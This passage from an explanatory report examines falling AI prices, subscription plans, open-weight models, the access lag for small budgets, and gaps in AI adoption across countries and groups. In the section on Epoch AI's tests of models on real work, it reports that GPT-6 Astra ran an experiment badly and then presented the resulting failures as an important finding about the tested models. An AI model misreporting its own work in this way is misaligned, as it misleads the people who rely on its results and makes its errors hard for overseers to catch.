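Poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. Suppose the earlier phase, in which the model learns from text, takes 1 unit of computing. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much, a tenfold increase in it raises the total only from 1.01 units to 1.10. Once the two phases are equal, the same increase raises the total 5.5-fold, from 2 units to 11. Ord believed that the leading companies were near that point. He concluded that most further gains from this approach would require many times more reasoning tokens, which customers would pay for on every use. A related essay in his series, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, suggests that the cost of agents' tasks may be growing faster than the length of those tasks.

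### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI accepted that harder tasks often need more steps and that customers pay for each step, but it disputed that such tasks stay expensive. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

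Epoch AI's overall estimate at the time was that the cost of a given task fell 5- to 10-fold per year. In its hypothetical example, a task costs $50,000 with the first model that can do it. Two years later, the task would cost $500 if costs fell tenfold per year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold. Epoch AI also noted that Ord's analysis of agents included only models that were the best available at release, so it could not show how cheap their abilities later became.

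Epoch AI also objects to the 10,000-fold figure because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts published by one company, and other methods of reinforcement learning might have steeper ones. The estimate also depends on which of Ord's numbers are used. At the rate implied by a rise from 33% to 66%, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 times as much training, rather than 10,000. Both figures support his view that training is the less efficient way to improve scores, but neither is precise enough for a forecast.

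The releases of 2026 only partly support Ord's view. Fable 5.1 used 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, as he would expect. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better results need many times more tokens. Companies do not publish how they achieved such gains, which could have come from better training methods, larger models or other changes.

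Ord argues that customers cannot avoid the cost of long reasoning by waiting for the seller to attract more users, and Epoch AI argues that they can avoid it by waiting for a cheaper model. Both are right, because Ord is concerned with the newest capability and Epoch AI with capability that already exists. A student who needs a clear explanation of photosynthesis can use last year's capability at a small fraction of last year's price. A law firm whose opponents use the best model available may not be able to wait, so its cost per task can stay high for as long as better models keep coming out.

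Epoch AI's evidence is also weaker for complex work than for short questions. Epoch AI warned that cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models may also need to be a certain size to perform well as agents, so the price of agent work might fall more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

### From a benchmark price to usable work

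A cost per benchmark task leaves out most of what it takes to get something usable. Software marks the answers, and a wrong one costs only the tokens that produced it. At work, somebody has to read the output, decide whether it is good enough, and repair it or ask again. A simple estimate of the cost of one usable result is

cost = model's attempt + human check + probability of failure × cost of repair

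Suppose a model's attempt at a task costs $3, and a worker paid $36 an hour spends 15 minutes checking it, which costs $9. Half the results need an hour of repair by the same worker. The expected cost is $3 + $9 + 0.5 × $36, or $30. If the model's price falls tenfold, the attempt costs 30 cents and the total falls to $27.30, which is only 9% less. A model that still costs $3 but whose results need repair only a fifth of the time lowers the total to $19.20, which is 36% less. For work that people have to check, better models can therefore save more than cheaper ones.

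According to O'Shei, Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task at the setting that earned its top score. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. The lowest cost per task is often available only to customers who can wait.

Benchmarks built from office work resemble real jobs more closely than other tests do, but they still differ from them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of these benchmarks and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. They concluded that models that improve on these benchmarks should also become more useful in practice, but that a high score would not mean a model could do a whole job.

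Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and judged them by the standards it sets for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the latest round, published in November 2026, met those standards. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's own capability index.

In the previous round, the models had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria, and wrote that they would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it.

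Some of the errors were easy to miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer would have to check how the experiment worked to notice this, which takes much longer than reading the conclusion. The 65% also overstates how much labour the models saved if the criteria they met were the easier ones. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that called for judgement.

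The test covers one research organisation and a small number of tasks, and Epoch AI's standards may be higher than those of many employers. It also leaves out work that models can already do. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step. The finding that no model met the standard therefore applies only to the remaining tasks. The model's charts need little repair, so further cuts in its price can lower the cost of making them.

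## What free, paid and open models give to different budgets

People who use a chat application benefit from cheaper tokens only if the seller passes on the savings through its plans. In 2026, sellers mostly kept their fees the same and changed what the plans included.

### Free plans

Since August 2026, free ChatGPT users have been able to send unlimited text messages. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the change, along with a Think button that makes the model reason for longer about a hard question. In October, free users moved to GPT-6 Luna, the company's cheapest current model, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

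Only text is unlimited on ChatGPT's free tier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate caps on file uploads, image generation, voice and data analysis. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) also lists caps on Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, and on two agent tools: Codex, which writes software, and Work, which produces things like documents and spreadsheets. OpenAI does not publish the size of these caps. Free users have one reasoning mode, while subscribers can choose among several levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes the August change as more chats with a weaker model.

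Cheap tokens probably made that offer possible. At list prices, a free user who sends ten messages a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and a 1,000-token answer, would cost 18 cents a month on GPT-6 Luna. The same use would have cost $27 on GPT-4 in 2023, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. If every answer used another 4,000 tokens for reasoning, the Luna cost would rise to 78 cents, but a company could still give that away to a great many people.

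OpenAI covers part of the cost with advertising. The ads appear in a "sponsored" section below the answer and are often for products related to the question. OpenAI says it does not show them in conversations about sensitive topics such as health. Engadget reported in August that the $8 Go plan had ads too, although OpenAI says on its page about the plan that it may test them.

Anthropic's free plan includes Sonnet as well as the small Haiku model, and the current version of Sonnet costs 20 times as much per input token as GPT-6 Luna. But Anthropic limits how much free users can send, does not publish the limit, and excludes the larger Opus and Fable models and its coding agent, Claude Code. People who can't pay can therefore chat without limit with a small model from OpenAI, chat a limited amount with a stronger one from Anthropic, or use both.

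### Paid plans

The table lists the main plans for individuals and the strongest model in each. The ChatGPT rows show GPT-6 models, though subscribers began getting their GPT-6.2 successors in November.

| Plan | Monthly price | Strongest model | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Unlimited text, caps on other tools |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 in the US | GPT-6 Luna | Unlimited text, higher caps on other tools |
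| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol in chat, GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex | 5 to 45 Astra messages per five hours, and a weekly limit |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Astra in chat, Work and Codex | No five-hour limit in Work and Codex |
| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet | Unpublished |
| Claude Pro | $20 (April 2025) | Opus, with Fable at extra cost | Five-hour and weekly limits |
| Claude Max | $100 | Fable, for up to half the weekly allowance | Five times Claude Pro's |

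VentureBeat's *Anthropic just launched a $200 version of Claude AI* gives the price of Claude Pro, and Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* gives the price of Max. Above Max, Anthropic sells Ultra, with ten times Claude Pro's weekly usage. Google has had similar tiers. In 2025 it charged $19.99 a month for AI Pro and $249.99 for AI Ultra, and in January 2026 it began selling a smaller plan, AI Plus, to Americans for $7.99.

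A $20 ChatGPT subscription includes some use of OpenAI's strongest class of model, GPT-6 Astra, but a $20 Claude Pro subscription doesn't include Anthropic's, Fable. Claude Pro subscribers have to buy usage credits to use Fable, and the cheapest Claude plan that includes it costs $100. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that the $20 ChatGPT plan allows 5 to 45 Astra messages in five hours, though one message can use far more of the allowance than another. The same subscriber could send 350 to 3,000 messages to GPT-6 Luna in that time, about 70 times as many.

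The three ChatGPT Pro plans differ mainly in how much use they allow. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, only the $500 plan includes Ultrafast, a faster version of the service that uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate. So subscribers to the most expensive plan get more speed and volume, but use much the same models as people paying $100.

#### Whether subscribers gain from cheaper tokens

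ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since 2023, but subscribers now get more for it. GPT-6.1 Sol, released four weeks after GPT-6 Astra, scored one point lower on the Intelligence Index at 22% of the cost per task. Plus subscribers can send Sol 15 to 160 messages in five hours, against 5 to 45 for Astra. Within a month, the same fee bought three to three and a half times as much work of nearly the same quality. Customers who pay by the token could get about 4.5 times as much work for their money, so most of the fall in price reached subscribers too.

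It reached them as extra use, which helps people a lot if they often reach the limit but makes no difference to those who never do.

#### Plans for poorer countries

ChatGPT Go is the closest thing OpenAI has to a regional plan. The company launched it in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, about $4.60, and now sells it in every country where ChatGPT is available. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, the plan costs $8 in the US and has local prices in some markets. At 399 rupees, Go costs about 2.2% of average income in India, compared with 9.6% for a $20 plan. At $8, it costs 9.6% of average income in Uganda.

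Go has fewer advantages over the free plan than it did at launch, when it offered ten times as many messages. Both plans now have the same model and unlimited text conversation, and OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* lists only extras such as more file uploads, more images and a longer memory. A student in Kampala who spends a tenth of an average income on Go gets no better answers than someone on the free plan. The cheapest plan with a better model still costs $20, a price that OpenAI sets in dollars.

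Anthropic has no standing discounts on its individual plans, but it charges eligible nonprofits less for its organisational plans. Paying can also be difficult in countries where few people have a credit card. In October, OpenAI began accepting MoMo, a Vietnamese mobile wallet, for subscriptions in Vietnam.

### Running an open model

An open-weight model on the user's own machine comes with no fee, no usage limit and no account. The main constraint is memory:

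memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs 15 gigabytes of memory, plus some for the conversation. An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes also needs memory for its other programs, so it can run a model with perhaps 15 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 336 gigabytes even at 4 bits, which is more than ten of the best gaming graphics cards hold together.

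In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best open models that fit on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory that then cost less than $2,500. The models on the card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that the lag in everyday use is probably longer, because developers may tune small open models for benchmarks more than they tune large ones. In October 2025, it put the average lag for open models of any size at about three months, but very few people could run the largest of them at home.

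A lag of under a year is short, but the card is poor value for most individuals. Its price would buy about 960,000 answers from GPT-6 Luna at 0.26 cents each, enough for 50 questions a day for 53 years. A Ugandan on an average income would have to save everything for two and a half years to buy one. The card is better value when people share it. A clinic or library that bought one for 50 users would spend a one-time $50 per user, plus electricity.

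Most people who want to use an open model cheaply will do better to pay a hosting company by the token than to run it on their own computer. But a local copy works without an internet connection and keeps the user's documents on their machine, and no company can withdraw it or change its terms.

### Limits that money does not lift

The general public cannot buy some models at any price. According to Anthropic's November launch announcement for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it. Customers lose nothing by using Fable for drafting, coding and most office work. The restriction disadvantages people who have a legitimate use in the restricted fields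 but no recognised institution behind them, such as a volunteer who looks after the security of widely used free software.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. Laboratories at American universities can apply for up to 30 free seats for a year, but they still need approval, which is meant to control who uses the model.

Other restrictions are brief. On 3 September, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to a small set of organisations and promised in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* to release it more widely within days. Subscribers were using it by the following week.

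Access also depends on location. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Residents of Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area can subscribe to ChatGPT Pro, but at launch they could not get dots, the always-on OpenAI agents included in the plan elsewhere. People in unsupported countries cannot get access by paying more, and open-weight models may be their only way to use anything near the frontier. Chinese users have better access to these than Iranians, because Chinese companies develop many of the strongest open models and host them in China.

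### The access lag

For everyone else, the difference between a large budget and a small one comes down to waiting. Suppose a capability costs p per task on the day it first goes on sale, its price falls r-fold a year, and a user can pay b per task. After t years, the price is p ÷ r^t. The user can afford it when that equals b, and taking logarithms gives the access lag:

access lag in years = ln(p ÷ b) ÷ ln(r)

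Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting costs $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index. Someone who has $8 a month for 30 such tasks can pay about 27 cents each, roughly a hundredth of that price. If the price falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for benchmark scores, that person could afford the tasks in about 1.8 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 13).

| Yearly fall in price | Budget 10 times too small | 100 times too small | 1,000 times too small |
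|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Epoch AI's average) | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 75-fold at first, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years | 0.6 years | 1.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu's hedonic index) | 4.5 years | 9.0 years | 13.5 years |

The lag is not very sensitive to budget because it grows with the logarithm of the shortfall. With a 13-fold fall, each tenfold shortfall in money adds only about eleven months. The rate of decline matters much more, so the disagreement between the price measures has practical consequences. Zhu's nine years would apply to a buyer who follows the market average, and the 1.8 years to one who always finds the cheapest model for the job. The first buyer can wait longer than the second even with ten times the money.

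The difference between two buyers' lags doesn't depend on the launch price. If one can pay 80 times as much as the other, which is the ratio of average incomes in the United States and Uganda, their lags differ by ln(80) ÷ ln(r) years, where r is the factor by which the price falls each year. The poorer buyer waits 1.7 years longer if the price falls 13-fold a year and 2.7 years longer if it falls 5-fold.

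The formula gives an infinite wait for a budget of zero, but in practice sellers decide how long free users wait. OpenAI's example model from January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at 30 cents a question. In August 2026, free ChatGPT users received GPT-5.6 Luna, which can match that score. On that test, they were at most about 18 months behind paying customers.

#### A constant lag

A steady fall in prices does not close this gap. If every new capability costs about the same at launch and its price then falls at the same steady rate, each one takes 1.8 years to reach the user with $8. That user would have the capabilities of early 2025 in December 2026 and those of early 2027 in December 2028. The user's tools would improve as fast as everyone else's but stay 1.8 years behind. The wait shortens only if prices fall faster, the budget grows or launch prices drop.

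The wait gets longer if launch prices rise. If the price of the newest capability doubled every year while the price of older ones fell 13-fold a year, the wait would grow by ln(2) ÷ ln(13), or about 0.27 years, with each year's new models. The evidence on launch prices is mixed, since Fable 5.1 cost more per task than Fable 5 but the flagships' token prices fell in November.

#### When being behind matters

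How much a 1.8-year lag matters depends on the task and on how much the best models improved in that time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models gained 1.30 logits a year on GPQA Diamond, or 2.3 logits over 1.8 years. When the best models score 95%, a user 1.8 years behind has a model that scores about 65%. If progress continues at the same pace until the best models score 99.9%, a user 1.8 years behind will have a model that scores 99%, and the lag will no longer matter for most purposes.

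For everyday uses that need only a good enough model, such as putting a hospital letter into plain words, people with small budgets wait only once, until a model that good becomes affordable.

Using an older model matters more when other people's tools affect the result. A small company that checks its website for security holes with a two-year-old model is exposed to attackers with a current one, even though its model would have been excellent if the attackers' tools hadn't improved. Like the law firm whose opponents use the best model, the company has to meet a standard that rises as the best models improve, so using an older model remains a disadvantage.

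A delay can also do lasting damage when early users can build on their lead. A firm that automates its bookkeeping two years before its rivals may use the savings to win their customers and keep them after the rivals catch up. Whether such leads last has to be determined from evidence, not from the formula.

When models improve quickly, they can go from doing a kind of work badly to doing it well within two years. In December 2024, agents could rarely finish long jobs without help. A user limited to models from that time would miss most of what agents can do today.

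### Whether low prices will last

All of this assumes that prices do not rise. There is some evidence that investors are subsidizing subscriptions. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200 plan because subscribers used it more than expected.

The $20 plan also looks generous to its heaviest users. At API list prices, an answer from GPT-6 Astra with 1,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs 26 cents. At the low end of OpenAI's estimated range, a Plus subscriber who used up the allowance for one five-hour window every other day would send 75 such messages a month, worth $19.50. Anyone who sends more pays less than the list price per token, if the weekly limit allows it. OpenAI doesn't necessarily lose money on the plan, since many subscribers use far less than they pay for and list prices presumably include a margin.

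The larger losses come from building new models. A company can earn money on every answer and still lose billions developing its next model. If investors lost patience, it could stop building new models before it raised the price of answers. New capabilities would then arrive more slowly, while existing ones could stay at the same price.

If sellers now charge half of what their service costs and had to start charging the full cost, prices would double and every access lag would lengthen by ln(2) ÷ ln(r) years, where r is the factor by which prices fall each year. That is about three months at 13-fold a year, five months at 5-fold, and 16 months at Zhu's rate. Except on the slowest estimate, ending a 50% subsidy would delay poorer users' access but not shut them out.

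#### Rationing

Sellers can also raise the effective price without changing the posted one. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI launched a $500 plan and announced that its $200 plan would soon include half as much Work and Codex usage for the same fee (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’: OpenAI’s DevDay adds a $500 plan*). For subscribers who used their full allowance, this would double the price per unit of usage.

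OpenAI abandoned the cut a month later after complaints, according to *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026). It also doubled the allowances on the $100 and $500 plans. On the $200 plan, it doubled them only for subscribers already on the lower allowance, which returned them to the old level. The episode suggests that competition and customer pressure restrain sellers. Such changes are hard to measure from outside because OpenAI has never published the size of the allowances.

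A shortage of computing would probably show up in the same way. Anthropic reserves the right to add weekly or monthly caps to manage capacity, and gives priority at busy times to subscribers on Max and above. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists priority in busy periods among the benefits of the $20 plan. Free users will be the first to notice when there are too few chips, even if prices stay the same.

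Advertising makes free plans less dependent on investors, especially in rich countries. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned $68 per user in the United States and Canada and about $5.50 in the Asia-Pacific region. Even the lower figure is about $1.80 a month, ten times the list price of the 300 short messages that a typical free user might send GPT-6 Luna. If chat advertising earned anything close to that, it could pay for unlimited text almost everywhere, but not for agents. Thirty tasks a month on GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $22 at 72 cents each, which is more than advertisers are likely to spend on anyone in a poor country. Free chat therefore seems likely to last, while free use of agents will probably stay rationed until agents become much cheaper.

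#### Open models as a ceiling

Open-weight models are the best protection against price rises, because competition between hosts keeps their price close to the cost of computing. If every closed seller doubled its prices, many customers could switch to an open model a few months behind the closed ones.

Most of the decline in open-model prices also seems to come from better algorithms, and those gains are permanent. Even if a chip shortage makes computing more expensive, developers will still know how to build a small model that does the work of a large one.

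Users of open models depend on developers continuing to release new ones. Developers spend up to hundreds of millions of dollars on models that they then give away, and they could stop if their investors or governments objected. Models that people had already downloaded would still work at the same low cost, but they would fall further behind the frontier each year.

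## Who uses AI when access is cheap

In most countries, anyone with a phone and an internet connection can send unlimited text messages to a free model about as good as the ones paying customers had 18 months earlier. Most people online still don't use AI, which is evidence against the third premise, that price is what keeps people out. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

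### Access, use and benefit

Researchers faced the same puzzle with the internet, where "digital divide" at first meant the difference between people who were online and people who were not. In a study published in 2002, the sociologist Eszter Hargittai watched 54 internet users, picked at random from a suburban American county, look things up online. They all had access, but they differed widely in whether they found what they were looking for and how long it took. Older people tended to do worse, and people with more experience did better. Hargittai called these differences in skill the second-level digital divide.

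The communication scholar Jan van Dijk argued in *The Deepening Divide* (2005) that people need four things in turn: a reason to want the technology, the equipment, the skills, and the time and occasion to use it. Later work added differences in what people gain from being online.

The access gap in AI is the difference between groups in who can obtain a tool. The use gap is the difference in who uses it, how often and for what. The benefit gap is the difference in what they gain. One gap can close while another widens, as in this invented case of two districts with 100 people each, before and after a good free plan becomes available.

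| | Rich district, before | Poor district, before | Rich district, after | Poor district, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who can get a good model | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| People who use one every week | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Hours saved per user per week | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total hours saved per week | 60 | 10 | 180 | 30 |

The free plan closes the access gap. The use gap grows from 20 people to 30, even though the rich district now has twice as many users as the poor one instead of three times as many. The benefit gap triples, from 50 hours a week to 150, while the ratio stays at six to one. A report could therefore present these results as progress by citing access or the ratio of users, or as a crisis by citing the gap in hours.

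### Use by country

Microsoft has published the most comparable figures, which estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 in 147 economies who used any generative AI product in each period. The table combines the first three periods from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the latest quarter's figures as reported by RYT9. The Global North here means wealthy industrial countries, including Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, and the Global South means the rest.

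| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North as a multiple of South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South has widened by almost three percentage points in a year, but it has hardly changed in relative terms. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) describes adoption in the North as growing nearly twice as fast as in the South, which is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0 in the second half of 2025). Relative to each group's starting level, use grew 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South in that half-year, and 26% and 24% over the whole period.

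The South is roughly three years behind the North in AI use, even though the ratio between them is constant. Use in the South rose 3.1 points in the last year and must rise another 6.7 to reach the North's mid-2025 level. At the current pace, that would take about one and a half years if growth stays constant in percent, or a little over two if it stays constant in points, in addition to the time that has passed since mid-2025.

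These figures are based on telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker, which Microsoft adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, its internet use and its population. The adjustment matters most where few people own a Windows computer, which includes most poor countries. Anyone who used AI even once in the period counts as a user. Surveys give quite different levels. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 56% of Norwegians and 20% of Italians aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in 2025. Microsoft's figures for the second half of that year were 46% and 28%. In the United States, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 55% of adults under 65 were using it in August 2025, about twice Microsoft's figure. The ranking of countries is probably more reliable than the levels, and the trend more reliable than either,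 provided that any bias stays constant.

#### How far income explains it

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that adoption correlates strongly with GDP per head, but Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are far above what their incomes predict, and the United States is below. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranked 24th in the second half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to 21st, with 33.0% adoption, while the Emirates had passed 70%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Half of the French use AI, although Americans have higher incomes and the same free plans.

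The link between income and AI use is particularly weak among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that income does not predict use in this group. In Microsoft's data, reported by IT-Online, 23.1% of working-age South Africans used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 12.4% of working-age people in Thailand, which has a somewhat higher income per head.

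Anthropic's data on its own product show much larger differences between countries. The company's series of reports, Anthropic's *Economic Index*, measures each country's use of Claude relative to its population:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

A value of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use equals its share of the working-age population. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic gave Singapore 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so Singapore used Claude 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria. Across countries, Anthropic found that 1% higher GDP per head went with 0.7% more use per person. If that held over the whole range, a country ten times as rich would use Claude five times as much per person (10^0.7), and the United States, which is 80 times as rich as Uganda, would use it about 21 times as much.

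Microsoft's ratio between North and South is less than 2. It differs from Anthropic's figure partly because it compares two broad averages, and partly because the two companies measure different things. Microsoft counts people, so someone who asked one question in March counts as much as a programmer who works with an agent all day. Anthropic counts conversations, on a product whose customers include many programmers. The contrast suggests that differences in how much people use AI are far larger than differences in whether they have tried it, though a single company's customers are weak evidence.

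People's uses of AI also vary with their country's income. Anthropic (2026) found in January that work was the most common use overall, but coursework had its largest share in the countries with the lowest income per head, and personal use had its largest share in rich countries. Early adopters with technical or academic purposes still dominate in countries with few users, and casual use comes later, as more people join.

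#### Whether the gap is narrowing

ChatGPT is by far the most widely used of these tools, and its spread looks more equal than Claude's. Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham, David Deming and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard analysed its consumer plans in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, around a tenth of the world's adults. Growth was fastest in low- and middle-income countries, and by May 2025 use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

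The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries can widen even when use grows faster in poor countries. Yan Liu and colleagues at the World Bank estimated from web traffic that in mid-2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 5.8% in upper-middle-income, 4.7% in lower-middle-income and 0.7% in low-income countries. (The upper-middle figure is low partly because the group includes China, where OpenAI does not offer the service.) If use then tripled in low-income countries, to 2.1%, and grew by half in high-income countries, to 36%, growth would be four times as fast in the low-income group. The high-income rate would fall from 34 times the low-income rate to 17 times, but the gap between them would widen from 23 percentage points to 34.

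The gap between countries in their use of Claude is widening even in relative terms. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of the total after adjusting for population, up from 45%. Use is converging across American states, where the share of the five states with the highest use fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026. Anthropic expects the states to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from two to five in its previous report. Convergence among the states is unsurprising because they face the same prices and most of the same conditions. Countries are not converging even though they also face the same prices, at least in dollars.

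The relative gap is flat for AI in general, narrowed for ChatGPT up to mid-2025, and has been growing for Claude. In Microsoft's figures, the only ones here that cover all products, the absolute gap has grown in every period.

### Differences within countries

Free plans have not evened out use within rich countries either. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they had ever used ChatGPT, which has had a free plan since its launch. Among those under 30, 58% had used it, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. About half of college graduates had used it, compared with 18% of adults with no more than a high-school education.

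Among people who use AI, those with more education devote a larger share of their use to work. In Chatterji and colleagues' sample, 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree concerned work, compared with 46% from those with one and 48% from those with some graduate education. The share was also larger for users in highly paid professions than for other employed users. Users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults.

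The best evidence on income comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey to official registers. They invited 100,000 workers in 11 occupations that language models are likely to affect, such as journalism, teaching and software development, and 18,000 completed the survey between November 2023 and January 2024. Half of the respondents had used ChatGPT. Users were younger and less experienced than non-users, but had earned slightly more before ChatGPT came out. Early users thus tended to be workers who were already doing better, even though an early experiment on writing had suggested that weaker workers had the most to gain.

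#### Women and men

Danish women were about 20 percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT than men in the same occupation, so different jobs cannot explain the gap. In *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (2024), Nicholas Otis, Solène Delecourt and colleagues combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and found that women were 20 to 25% less likely than men to use generative AI. The gap held in nearly every region, sector and occupation.

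On one measure, that gap has since closed. Chatterji and colleagues classified ChatGPT users by whether their first names were typically masculine or feminine. About 80% of users had masculine names in the first months after the launch in late 2022, compared with 48% in June 2025. The method misses names that both sexes share and covers only one product, but error is unlikely to explain a shift that large.

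Equal numbers of men and women can still use chatbots differently. Users with feminine names sent more messages about writing and practical guidance, while those with masculine names sent more about technical help. At work, closing the gender gap in use seems to depend partly on the employer. In a second Danish survey round, covering 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces, Humlum and Vestergaard found a gap of about 12 percentage points where employers did not encourage chatbot use and about 5 points where they did.

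### What keeps people out when the model is free

Microsoft publishes the share of people in each half of the world who have what they need to use AI. Each row includes only people who also meet the condition above it.

| Share of population | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Uses the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
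| Used AI, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

In the South, AI users amount to 32% of the people with basic digital skills (15.4 ÷ 48.2). If the South had as many such people as the North and they used AI at the same rate, its overall rate would be 22.4%, and the gap would shrink from 12.1 points to 5.1. On this rough calculation, electricity, connections and skills account for seven of the twelve points. The true share is probably lower, since the people who come online last tend to be older and poorer and might use AI less than those already online. The rows also cover different populations, because Microsoft counts AI users only among people of working age.

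The same calculation for the North gives 39%. Roughly six in ten people there with electricity, a connection and the skills did not use AI in the quarter, though nearly all of them had access to a free plan.

#### Phones and data

For people who are offline, the prices that matter are those of phones and data, so a further fall in token prices does not help them. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, estimates that about 3.1 billion people live within reach of a mobile broadband signal but do not use it, some ten times the number who live out of reach. The cheapest internet-enabled phone costs the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries about half a month's income.

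Once someone has a phone, a text chat uses very little data. Daniel Björkegren and colleagues analysed 40,350 questions that 469 teachers in Sierra Leone sent to a chatbot over 17 months, and compared the answers with the web pages Google returned for the same questions. The average web page used 3,107 times as much data as the chatbot's answer. A thousand web pages cost $2.41 in data alone, while a thousand chatbot answers cost 30 cents in total. Other teachers, who did not know which source each answer came from, rated the chatbot's answers as more helpful. For people who pay for data by the megabyte, cheap AI can therefore be a better bargain than the free web. This is the strongest reason to hope that falling prices will help the poor, but it applies to text, since video, images and long agent sessions use far more data.

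Location limits access to AI less than provider restrictions suggest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic serves Iran or Russia, yet Microsoft's figures show that the share of people using AI rose by 31% in Iran and 25% in Russia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Open-weight models, local products or connections that hide the user's location could all explain this, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

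#### Language

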